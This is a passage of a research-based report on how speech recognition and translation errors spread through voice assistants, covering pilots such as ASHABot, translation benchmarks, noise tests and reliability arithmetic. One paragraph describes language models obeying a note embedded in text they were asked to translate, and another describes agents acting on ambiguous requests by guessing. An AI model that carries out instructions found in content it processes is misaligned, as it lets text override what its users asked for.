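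WMT, an annual conference, runs the main public comparison of translation systems. Its 2025 test included YouTube clips that the organisers had transcribed with Whisper. Whisper almost never punctuated Japanese, so they used a second model to add punctuation. Professional translators then scored the translations from 0 to 100 while watching the original video, so recognition errors counted against the translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report the best system's score for each type of text. Speech had the lowest score in 10 of 14 language pairs. For English to Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 83.0 on news. Kocmi and colleagues think recognition errors are the likely cause of the lower speech scores, but the speech passages were also about 50% longer than the news passages and more conversational.

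The 2026 test included human translators, which helps to separate these explanations. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues entered a system that chose among translations from seven models, and their paper *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the human scores. People translating from scratch scored 83.4 on spoken material and 83.8 on everything else, while the system scored 69.2 and 80.2 on the same passages. People translated speech about as well as other material, but the system scored about 11 points lower on speech.

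The system's loss depended on which model's translation it picked. Spoken passages averaged 80.1 when it picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 52.5 when it picked one from a smaller open model. Other systems' scores suggest that the two sets of passages were about equally difficult. Faulty transcripts seem to harm small models' translations far more than large models', which is a problem for services that use small models to save money.

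### How an ASHA became "hope"

Both kinds of loss occurred during the pilot of ASHABot, the assistant for Indian community health workers. Microsoft Research and the non-profit Khushi Baby built it for WhatsApp, and it answered in Hindi from government guidelines and training handbooks. When it could not find an answer there, it replied "I don't know" and sent the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise the health workers.

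In a pilot that Ramjee and colleagues ran from March to May 2024, Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and checked the replies. They marked 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete, and 9 as inaccurate. The other 75 replies, a fifth of the total, were "I don't know", mainly because of errors in transcription and translation.

Some translation errors came from the health workers' title. India calls these workers ASHAs, short for Accredited Social Health Activists, and *āshā* is also the Hindi word for hope. The translator turned "ASHA" into "hope". The software then searched the handbooks with a question about hope and found nothing useful, so GPT-4 replied that it did not know. Because the bot answered only from its documents, the mistake led to a refusal instead of a wrong answer, but each refusal still created work for busy midwives.

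Ramjee and colleagues then compared three ways of giving the question to GPT-4. The original Hindi alone produced 32 "I don't know" replies, the English translation alone 35, and the two together 32. They chose to send both. A difference of three replies is too small to show that either language works better, and a count of refusals does not show whether the additional answers were right. Sending both does let the model see that the word translated as "hope" was "ASHA" in the original.

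The developers handled transcription separately. The recogniser often transcribed "Antara", an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna", so they wrote a small dictionary of corrections that began with four word pairs. They also began attaching the transcript to the bot's "I don't know" replies to voice messages, so that health workers could check it and ask again. The midwives received the original recording along with the transcript, because an earlier service built on the same software had sent its experts only text, which led to misunderstandings.

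Users in the pilot found the bot's Hindi "too pure", so Khushi Baby rated 26 answers that both Microsoft's Azure translator and GPT-4 had translated from English. On a scale from 1 (very easy to understand) to 5 (very hard), Azure averaged 1.92 and GPT-4 1.58. The developers switched to GPT-4, although the ratings varied so much that 26 answers can hardly settle which translator was easier to understand.

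These counts are from 2024, and the model tested is now several generations old. They show how a name can make an answer go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often that would happen with a current model.

### How good is translation in 2026?

On clean text, the best models now translate languages with little training data almost as well as major languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, includes a wide comparison in which two language models scored every translation from 0 to 100 against a human reference.

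| System | English paired with 31 better-resourced languages | English paired with 64 lower-resource languages | Pairs without English or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Hy-MT3, large | 94.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Hy-MT3, small | 88.2 | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 83.7 |

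The three general models at the top lose 0 to 1.4 points on the lower-resource languages, while Microsoft's commercial service loses almost ten and Tencent's smallest model about eleven. Callers will probably notice which translator a service uses if they speak a smaller language, but may hardly notice if they speak a major one. Unlike Tencent's own models, the general models worked through each translation in steps before answering, which takes time that a phone service may not have.

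Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because the scoring method is not much better than chance at picking the better of two translations. When Tencent tested it on pairs of translations of the same text, it agreed with the experts' final verdict 60% of the time. Professional annotators averaged 55%, and most of them did worse than the method.

The differences between systems are larger again on harder texts. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares a model from the company Cohere with other systems on the WMT26 texts, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Cohere's model scored 83.6, DeepL's translation system 81.4, and Google Translate 68.2. Google Translate scored almost the same on European languages (68.0) as on Middle Eastern and Asian ones (68.4). The test includes instructions on how to translate each text, which probably put a plain translation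 service at a disadvantage.

Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere also had people check one strong system, and they found at least one major error in 24% of the passages. The rate was 11.5% for Italian, 28.9% for Japanese, 34.9% for Arabic and 37.1% for German. Plenty of training data evidently does not guarantee a reliable translation, though the figures also depend on how strict each language's annotators were.

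For some languages, even human ratings may not show how good a translation is. In the WMT25 test of English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, four annotators gave the best system an average of 9.8 out of 100 and the professional human translation 9.6, but they barely agreed with one another. Either the professional translation was very poor or the ratings were unreliable, so the test doesn't show how well software translates Maasai.

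The WMT translations that people scored in 2025 and 2026 were also all from English, Czech, Japanese or Chinese, and none were into English, the direction that matters most for a question. The results therefore describe the translation of an assistant's answers better than the translation of users' questions.

The *Last Translation Benchmark* covers that direction, but as a stress test. On a subset of 911 text examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules 37% to 44% of the time, depending on which model checked the output, compared with 28% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% to 4% for Google Translate. Contributors could see the output of all three while searching for sentences that most models would get wrong, which lowered the scores. The figures show that some sentences still cause errors even in systems that score 95 on ordinary ones, but they don't estimate how often users will encounter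 such sentences.

### What a translation service returns

The standard translation interfaces from Google, Microsoft and Amazon take text and the languages to translate from and to, and return translated text. As of 2025, none of them returned a score for how likely the translation was to be correct. If the developer left out the source language, the service reported the one it detected. Microsoft attached a confidence value to that detection, and Google offered one through a separate request. The value describes only the choice of language. It can be high for Hindi even when the translation is wrong, or when a recogniser has written Telugu speech in Hindi script.

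Amazon's interface also listed the glossary terms the service had applied. Microsoft's could show which source words each translated word came from and where the service had divided the text into sentences. Those sentence divisions could help a developer find badly placed breaks in a transcript.

All three let developers supply a glossary of required translations. An entry that keeps "ASHA" as "ASHA" would have prevented the error in the pilot, but it could also match the ordinary word for "hope" in a question that begins "I hope". A glossary does not help when the recogniser has already replaced a word, as when it writes "Anna" for "Antara". When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained their model to follow glossaries, they added irrelevant entries, because otherwise a model could score well by copying every entry into its output.

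In the glossary test, Google Translate used the required term 38% of the time and DeepL 48%, compared with 92% for the open model Gemma 4 31B. Part of that gap may come from how each system received the glossary. A language model reads it in the prompt, while a translation service normally takes it as a separate setting.

Language models are also less predictable because they can mistake the text they are translating for an instruction. One example in the *Last Translation Benchmark* asks for a French translation of a text containing a note that says the target language should be Japanese. Most language models followed the note and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate translated the text into French. Users often phrase their questions as requests, so a developer who translates with a language model has to make clear that it should translate the request and not carry it out.

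Another difference is that, as of 2025, the default translation models of the three cloud services had no dated version that a developer could keep using, so a supplier could update a model without changing its name. A question translated correctly in March might be translated differently in June, with nothing in the reply to explain why. Suppliers of language models often publish dated versions, so Kanojia and colleagues, for instance, could record that they used the GPT-5.5 release of 24 April 2026.

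A developer can add the missing score with quality estimation, in which a separate model rates a translation without a human reference. Kanojia and colleagues used such models to pick the best of several translations for 3,277 documents and found that the scores sometimes favoured fluent text in the wrong language over correct translations. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 came out in another language, nearly always Russian. A simple language identifier found 154 wrong-language documents in all, 127 of them transcripts of speech. Subtracting points from translations in the wrong language eliminated all 154, but the identifier also mislabelled nine correct Indonesian documents as Malay.

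## What does the language model do with a wrong question?

The language model usually receives one sentence of text, with no sign that an earlier stage introduced an error. Suppose a farmer asks how to grow mushrooms on straw, and the model receives "How do I grow mosquitoes on straw?" It can work out that the farmer probably meant mushrooms, answer literally about mosquitoes, ask what the farmer meant, or decline to answer.

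The odd wording gives the model a chance to notice the error in this case. But if the farmer asks what to do about the mushrooms in the shed, the model might receive "What should I do about the mosquitoes in my shed?" That is an ordinary question, so the model will almost certainly answer it, and the farmer will get good advice about mosquitoes. As of September 2026, FarmerChat had no step that could prevent this. Singh and colleagues have designed a check to catch bad transcripts but have not yet measured how well it works.

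### What the model can recover from context

Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues had annotators decide which recognition errors would almost certainly make Amazon's Alexa fail (*Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants*). "Turn all kitchen lights off" became "turn off kitchen lights off", which still conveys the request. "Play the way I tend to be" became "play the way I tender he", which loses the song title. Software that compares the meaning of two sentences could not always separate serious errors from harmless ones. Among 476 requests that it rated as moderately changed, the annotators judged 225 errors serious and 251 harmless.

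Language models can repair many errors when a transcript is clearly wrong. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025), Pulikodan, K and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to correct transcripts of English speech. Its corrections cut the word error rate from 44.1% to 21.5% on political speeches transcribed by a very small version of Whisper. On clear read speech, where the error rate was only 2.8%, they raised it to 4.3% because the model also changed words that were right. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (2025) reports that language models misread faulty Chinese questions or corrected them too much. One reason it gives is that a text-only model has no access to how a character sounds.

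Pulikodan and colleagues also tested how recognition errors change answers. They had one model write questions about each recording, and GPT-4o mini answered each question twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. GPT-4o then judged whether the two answers meant the same. With the large version of Whisper, 14.8% of answers differed on one set of read speech, where the word error rate was 5.6%, and 43.5% differed on the political speeches, where it was 19.0%. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, but the researchers did not report how often two answers from the same correct text disagree.

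The very small Whisper model made more than twice as many word errors on the political speeches, but only slightly more answers changed (47.2%). Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that recognisers of all sizes tend to miss the same uncommon words, which language models often fail to restore. In a farming service, those words are likely to include the names of pests and chemicals.

### A Korean test with seven levels of noise

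Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested whether a stronger language model copes better with a bad transcript. They took 1,500 written Korean questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and had Google's speech synthesiser read the questions aloud. They then mixed in noise at seven levels, measured in decibels (dB). At +20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3 and gave each language model the transcript and the correct passage.

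Jung and Choi scored answers by how much they overlapped with the correct answer. With the original written questions, SOLAR 10.7B scored 66.3 out of 100, Qwen2.5 7B 81.9, Qwen2.5 32B 84.9 and EXAONE 3.5 32B 87.0. The table shows what share of its score each model kept when given transcripts instead.

| Noise level | Characters wrong | SOLAR 10.7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | EXAONE 3.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
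| No added noise | 3.2% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| +20 dB | 3.5% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| +5 dB | 6.9% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 84% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 71% | 63% | 68% | 67% |

The models lost almost nothing in light noise and about a third of their scores in the heaviest noise. The loss depended much more on the transcript than on the model. EXAONE gave better answers than SOLAR throughout, and its score at −5 dB (71.8) was higher than SOLAR's with perfect text, but EXAONE did not recover more of what the recogniser had lost. Some of that information was still in the audio, since a model that took the audio directly did better than the comparable cascade at every noise level.

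In Korean, a single wrong character can change the subject of a question, because each written character represents a whole syllable and many word parts of Chinese origin are only one syllable long. In one example, the question was about the calendar of the Qing dynasty, but the model received "first dynasty".

Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the correct question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.7 on these, compared with 81.9 on the full set of correct questions. This comparison is rough because the 1,206 cases may include a larger share of difficult questions. In 88% of the cases, the wrong character was in a word that carries meaning, and the model scored 64.3. In the rest, it was in a particle, which marks a word's role in the sentence, and the model scored slightly higher, at 67.7.

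Warning the models about possible errors did not help. Jung and Choi added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asking the model to infer what the speaker meant. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the note changed the scores of three models by less than one point and lowered SOLAR's by 3.7 points. A general warning does not identify the wrong word, and nothing marks a normal phrase like "first dynasty" as an error.

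A real service would probably lose more accuracy than these models did. Jung and Choi always supplied the correct passage, which may be why the models kept two-thirds of their scores with half the characters wrong. A model given a passage about the Qing calendar can infer what the question is likely to be, but a farming service has to find the passage using the faulty question. The speech also came from one synthetic voice, without the hesitations or background speakers of a farmer's call. Jung and Choi left out questions containing digits, so we can learn little from the test about errors in doses and dates. However, all four were open models released by 2024, and a current frontier model might make better use of the context.

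### Newer models and assistants that take action

Tests from 2026 include stronger models, often in assistants that call other software to carry out a request, such as changing a booking. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted 313 written examples from a tool-use test into synthetic speech and transcribed them with an OpenAI recogniser. Three models then had to choose the right software function and fill in its details. Scores fell from 73.0 with the original text to 71.3 with the transcripts for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, from 64.0 to 58.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and from 62.2 to 58.9 for Qwen3-Omni. The strongest model lost the least, which suggests that better models may recover slightly more, but three models are too few to settle it.

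Vague wording lowered scores far more than transcription did. When Laskar and colleagues rewrote the text requests to be ambiguous, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.9 points and Qwen3-Omni's by 24.6, with no speech involved. A recogniser that drops the name of a crop also turns a clear request into a vague one. The average loss from transcription may therefore hide very large losses on a few requests.

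Names and codes are especially hard for the model to recover. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone calls to airline, human resources and IT support desks. Among the seven cascades tested, those that transcribed more of the names, dates and codes correctly also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others. A confirmation code with one wrong character matches no booking, and the model cannot work out the right character by reasoning.

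The choice of language model still mattered. Two of the cascades used the same recogniser, and the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks, while the one with GPT-5.4 mini completed 47%. But even cascades with stronger models did worse with poor audio. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the callers a French accent and added café noise, the cascades' average completion rate fell by 19 percentage points.

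### How often the model asks or declines

Models often guess when they should ask for clarification. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested seven models that take in audio directly. The researchers used noise to cover the part of each recording that held the answer, then asked the models a written question about it. In one recording, a speaker who likes Miami asks which city the other person likes most, and noise covers the reply, "Boston". The models named other cities.

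A model got one point for asking about the missing information, half a point for a plain refusal and nothing for any other response. GPT-4o scored 25.4 out of 100 on short conversations, so it asked or declined at most 51% of the time. Gemini 2.5 scored 63.0 on those but only 11.2 on longer recordings, where it asked or declined at most 22% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1.0 on the short conversations, although it answered 77% of the questions correctly when the recordings were intact.

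Most models did better when Huang and colleagues covered a longer stretch of the recording, which made the gap more obvious. In a cascade, the language model may receive a complete sentence with no sign of a gap, because the recogniser often replaces a word covered by noise with another word that fits.

Newer models also tend to act on unclear requests. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf, and 28 of its tasks required the agent to identify an item from an ambiguous request. The Terra model completed 23 of them, but in 20 it chose the item while the request still had at least two possible readings. A Gemini model did the same in 18 of its 21 successes. The test involved no misheard requests, but it shows that a high success rate can include many lucky guesses.

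A clarifying question helps only if the system understands the reply. In *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a package to 15 Oak Street. If the assistant hears "fifty" and places the order, the package goes to the wrong address. If it asks for the number, it still has to hear the answer correctly and use it in the order.

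Spoken corrections can fix errors, but the system can also mishear them. In *Interactive ASR* (2026), one round of correction reduced the rate of errors in meaning from 14.1% to 6.0% on one English test, and a second round reduced it to 3.7%. The remaining failures came mainly from new recognition errors in the corrections. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a user who spelled out the name D-U-N-Z-O, which the system wrote as "Zoe".

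In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) asked speakers to repeat only the part of a sentence that the recogniser had probably misheard. This lowered the word error rate by up to 24% in relative terms on recordings of meetings and dinner parties. They note that some errors persist even after a clear repetition, because two words sound the same. Repeating the word might not help the farmer who said *mushraum* either, since the same accent would produce the same sounds.

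A service can make the model decline more often by telling it to answer only from supplied documents. ASHABot followed that rule and declined a fifth of the questions in its pilot. The rule prevents some wrong answers, but when the model declines, the user has to ask again or wait for a person.

### How one wrong word affects later turns

With each new question, the software normally sends the language model the earlier questions and answers as text, because the model does not remember the conversation by itself. If the first transcript contains "mosquitoes", that word stays in the history, and the model's answer will probably repeat it several times. If the farmer next asks "How much water do they need?", the model will take "they" to mean mosquitoes, even if the recogniser transcribes the question perfectly.

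*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) analyses how such errors persist. An assistant that helps someone choose a flight narrows the options with each of the user's replies. If it mishears "after 6 p.m." as "before 6 p.m.", it removes the flight the user wants, and later replies only narrow the remaining options. When the user rejects a suggestion, the assistant learns that the suggestion is wrong, but not which earlier reply it misunderstood.

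In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 simulated customer service tasks in English. The agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks with noise, varied accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. The most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. Agents misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and could not move on to the caller's request. The agents processed audio directly, so these errors did not come from a separate speech recogniser. Mishearing explains only part of the gap with GPT-5, because logic errors were as common as transcription errors in the failures that the researchers linked to realistic audio.

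Speech in earlier turns can hurt a model's performance more than speech in the latest turn. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested six models that accept audio on 354 conversations in ten languages. Performance fell most for Muse-Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when spoken turns replaced written ones. Both improved more when the researchers replaced the earlier spoken turns with transcripts than when they replaced only the latest turn. This may be partly because the earlier turns contain more speech. The researchers kept the assistant's previous replies fixed, so the test could not show whether one wrong answer leads to another.

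Users can try to correct an error, but models often handle spoken corrections badly. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), models passed an average of 18% of the tasks in which speakers revised something they had said.

Document search can make a misheard word look more credible. The search software returns the stored passages that most closely match the question, so a question about mosquitoes brings back advice on mosquito control. The language model then receives a question and several trusted passages that agree with it, but they agree because the search used the same wrong word. A small collection may have nothing on the wrong subject, as when ASHABot searched its handbooks for "hope", and the service can then decline to answer. A larger collection is more likely to contain something that fits the mistake. Some services also use the conversation history to turn a follow-up question into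 a complete search query, which carries the wrong word into the next search.

### When a safety filter reads the translation

Many services check questions and answers with a safety filter, which looks for dangerous content and can block it or trigger a warning. If the filter runs after inbound translation, it checks the translated question instead of the user's original words.

The Hindi word *davā* can mean medicine or pesticide, so a single reasonable translation could cause the filter to err in either direction. In one hypothetical case, a farmer with insects on a crop asks how much *davā* will kill them all. If the translator chooses "medicine", the question becomes how much medicine will kill them all, and the filter may block a routine question about pests. In another, someone who has swallowed pesticide says that they drank the *davā*. If the translation is "I drank the medicine",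 the filter is unlikely to flag it, and the caller may not get urgent advice.

Speech recognition can cause the same errors before translation begins. Some of the text that Whisper invented in the American interview recordings described violence, and a sentence like that could make a filter block a harmless question. A recogniser can also drop the word that would have triggered a warning.

Developers can run the filter on the original transcript as well as on the translation. This helps if the filter understands the user's language, but it cannot fix transcription errors. Blocking a question when either check flags it would stop more dangerous questions but also more harmless ones. A filter that takes the recording as input does not depend on the transcript, but it may not be more reliable. Ivry and colleagues cite research in which harmful speech detection depended heavily on the judging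 model and the kind of input it received.

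## Do the errors multiply along the chain?

Developers often estimate the reliability of a cascade by multiplying the success rates of its stages, but the result is often too low. By this estimate, four fairly good components can make a mediocre service. The calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, but questions that cause errors at one stage tend to cause errors at the others too.

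### The product rule and its bounds

Suppose a voice service takes 100 calls. The recogniser gets the question wrong in 10% of them, inbound translation goes wrong in 8%, the language model gives a bad answer in 15%, and outbound translation spoils the answer in 6%. These are made-up rates. If the stages fail independently, so that a failure at one stage does not change the chance of failure at another, the overall success rate is the product of the four success rates:

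0.90 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.66

About 66 of the 100 callers get a good answer, although every stage works at least 85% of the time. Multiplying the success rates predicts 34 bad calls. Adding the four failure rates gives 39, because the sum counts a call twice if it fails at two stages.

The number of calls that go wrong twice depends on whether the stages struggle with the same questions.

| How the failures fall | Good answers per 100 calls |
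|---|---|
| No call goes wrong at more than one stage | 61 |
| The stages fail independently | 66 |
| Every failure falls among the 15 calls that the language model gets wrong | 85 |

At worst, the chain's success rate is 100% minus the sum of the stages' failure rates, and at best it equals the success rate of the weakest stage. Here, multiplying the stages' success rates could underestimate the chain's success rate by up to 19 points but overestimate it by at most 5.

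*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how wrong the product can be. Two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives 25%. But if both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, they succeed together 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other needs tails, they never succeed together.

For two stages with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

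p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With no correlation, only the product is left. For the recogniser and the inbound translator above, the product is 82.8%. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises it to 85.2%.

The product of the stages' success rates is always exact if each rate is measured only on the calls that every earlier stage got right. These rates are hard to measure because someone has to follow real calls through the whole system and check the result at each stage. Testing each component separately on its own test set is much easier, which is probably why most estimates rely on it.

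Engineers use the same reasoning for other chains of software. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for building automated workflows, reports that software in a clinical pilot created orders in the health record in 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, ten such steps would all succeed only about 74% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because one outage can make several steps fail together, and retries and staff catch other failures.

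A voice service's success rate can even fall outside the range of 61% to 85%, because the range assumes that an error at any stage ruins the call, and a later stage may repair it. If the language model repaired half of the recogniser's errors, for instance, the product would rise from 66% to 70%. With enough repairs, including repairs to the language model's own answers, success could exceed 85%.

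The range also assumes that each stage does as well in the chain as it did when tested alone. But the Gikuyu recogniser worked well only until developers connected it to translation software. A chain with several mismatches like that could do worse than 61%.

### Hard sentences are hard for every stage

*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (Rayner, Carter and colleagues, 1994) tested the product rule on a system that translated spoken English air travel requests into spoken Swedish. The test used 1,001 requests new to the system and divided the processing into four phases. First, a recogniser transcribed the request. Second, a grammar program worked out its structure and meaning. The third phase did the same analysis with a smaller, faster grammar adapted to travel requests, and the fourth produced the Swedish sentence.

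When a request fails at the first phase, a developer normally can't tell how the later phases would have handled it. Rayner and colleagues therefore corrected wrong results by hand where they could and let the remaining phases continue. They could then check whether a misrecognized request would have failed later anyway.

The grammar program would often have failed on the misrecognised requests anyway. The recogniser transcribed 789 requests acceptably and 212 unacceptably. The grammar program failed on 10.5% of the 789 and on 36.3% of the 212, even though it was given perfect transcripts of the 212. The table shows the success rates for all four phases, calculated from the researchers' counts.

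| Phase | All requests, with earlier errors corrected | Only requests with no earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Analysis with the full grammar | 84.0% | 89.5% |
| Analysis with the smaller grammar | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Translation into Swedish | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| Product | 46.5% | 53.8% |

The middle column holds the rates that a developer would get by testing each phase separately on correct input. Multiplied together, they predict that 53.5% of requests will fail, but only 46.2% did. The right-hand column gives the true rate because it counts only requests that had gone well up to that point.

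Long sentences are hard for every component, so length might explain the pattern. Rayner and colleagues checked this by repeating the calculation for the 688 requests of ten words or fewer. The gap did not shrink. The product predicted a failure rate of 45.1%, but the actual rate was 37.8%.

They thought it more likely that some requests are more typical than others. The components had learned from similar data, and the developers had put most of their effort into common sentences, so a request with unusual words or word order was hard for the recogniser, the grammar and the translator alike. Modern components learn from far more data, but the same thing probably still happens. A local name for a crop pest, for example, is likely to be rare in the recordings that trained the recogniser, the texts that trained the translator and the farming manuals that the service searches.

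This makes tests of single components misleading. The full grammar succeeded on 84.0% of all requests but on 89.5% of those that reached it with a correct transcript, because recognition failures had already removed many of the hard requests. Testing the grammar separately therefore understated how well it performed in use.

The benefit of fixing one component is also easy to overestimate. Correcting the transcripts of the 212 misheard requests got only 101 of them through both grammar phases. About 175 would have got through if these requests had been as easy as the others. The extra requests that a better recogniser gets right are mostly harder ones, which the later stages are more likely to get wrong.

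The Swedish system used hand-written grammar rules and a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current services. The judges were also strict, and normally marked a transcript as wrong if it had "a" in place of "the". The 46.2% figure counts every request with a wrong transcript as a failure, even where later stages might have repaired the error and produced a correct Swedish translation.

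Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in a modern system. They had a language model carry out household tasks in a simulated home, with up to 50 steps per attempt, and counted a step as correct if it did not take the model further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49.0% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake, but the actual rate was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the calculation gave 13.9% and the actual rate was 27.4%.

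They also gave models chains of four unrelated questions. In three of the four versions of this test, a mistake on one question hardly affected the chance of a mistake on another. In the fourth, where models answered a set of maths problems in one conversation, mistakes were weakly linked. The product rule may therefore work well for unrelated steps, but in a voice service every stage works on the same question.

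### When a later stage repairs the error

A language model can sometimes work out what a caller meant, as with the farmer who seemed to be asking how to grow mosquitoes on straw. Which errors it can repair depends heavily on the information it receives.

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with written maths problems. Four language-model stages worked on each problem in turn, and each received only the output of the stage before. When the researchers put a wrong intermediate result into the first stage's output, the share of correct answers with the model Qwen3-14B fell from 57% to 21%. It fell less, from 87% to 60%, when the three later stages also received the original problem. Most of the protection came from giving the problem to the second stage, which received the faulty output directly.

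The benefit came from the content of the problem. Most of the benefit disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks. The test used only 120 problems, and the injected error was more obvious than a misheard word usually is.

Most voice services resemble a chain in which each stage receives only the previous stage's output. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (2020) formally states the assumption behind this design, which is that the translation does not depend on the sound once the transcript is given.

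Even the last stage can correct errors if it has the user's own words. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which a model translates a written question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. The final translation step normally receives only the English answer, but the researchers also gave it the original question, the English question and the model's reasoning.

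One Portuguese question was about the main ingredient of *chanfana*. The model treated this as a Spanish dish and answered lamb. The final step, which had access to the Portuguese question, identified the dish as Portuguese and changed the answer to goat. In another case, the inbound translation turned a Chinese street sweet made of sugar into generic "candy figurines". The model then wrongly described the sweets as less fragile than clay figures, and the final step corrected this.

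Mazumder and colleagues compared the two designs on ten tests with three models. The fuller design was significantly better in 18 of the 30 test-model combinations and significantly worse in two. The two smaller models gained more than GPT-4o mini, probably because they made more correctable mistakes. The extra text can also mislead a model that already had the right answer.

### When a later stage seems to make it worse

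*Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested whether a more sophisticated document search makes up for speech recognition errors. A speech synthesiser read out English questions in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents. Whisper transcribed them, a search system found relevant passages, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. Each question needed facts from several documents. Bao compared a simple search with one that links documents through the names in them and searches again after each step of reasoning.

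The Nigerian-accented voice produced the most recognition errors. The table compares the scores for that voice with the scores for the correct written question. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer matches the right one.

| Test | Search | Correct text | Nigerian-accented speech | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Simple | 61.7 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 17% |
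| HotpotQA | Elaborate | 73.0 | 58.8 | 14.2 | 19% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Simple | 46.8 | 33.1 | 13.7 | 29% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Elaborate | 64.5 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 30% |
| MuSiQue | Simple | 28.2 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 15% |
| MuSiQue | Elaborate | 38.1 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 19% |

Bao concludes that the elaborate search amplifies recognition errors, because it lost between 36% and 67% more points than the simple one. But the elaborate search also started with higher scores, and as a share of those scores (last column) its losses were only slightly larger. It still gave better answers to the misheard questions on all three tests, so recognition errors are no reason for a developer to avoid it.

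Most of the damage came from wrongly transcribed names. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the transcript contained at least one wrong name in 87% to 96% of the questions that the system answered correctly from text but wrongly from speech. If the search starts from the wrong name, later rounds can do little to correct the error.

Jung and Choi saw a similar pattern in their Korean test, where strong and weak language models kept nearly the same share of their scores at each noise level. In both studies, recognition errors removed roughly a fixed fraction of the score the rest of the system could achieve. Average scores would follow this pattern if errors multiplied along the chain.

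### Swapping in a correct input

To find which stage causes a loss, researchers replace one stage's output with a correct, human-made version, called an oracle input, and compare the final results. The corrections in the Swedish test worked this way. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a cascade that translated Spanish phone conversations into English. The translations scored 32.5 BLEU with the recogniser's transcripts and 58.2 with correct ones, so recognition errors lowered the score by 44%. When the researchers added random errors to 10% of the transcript, the score fell to 25.7.

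A swap of this kind shows the most that a perfect recogniser could improve the system if nothing else changed. To find out how two losses combine, researchers have to measure each one alone and then both together.

### Adding up the losses in a Telugu quiz

*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) made all of these measurements for spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Its 2,001 questions come from quiz videos on YouTube and cover science, general knowledge, politics, history, culture and geography. The recordings average about four and a half seconds. Annotators checked the transcripts and translated every question into English by hand.

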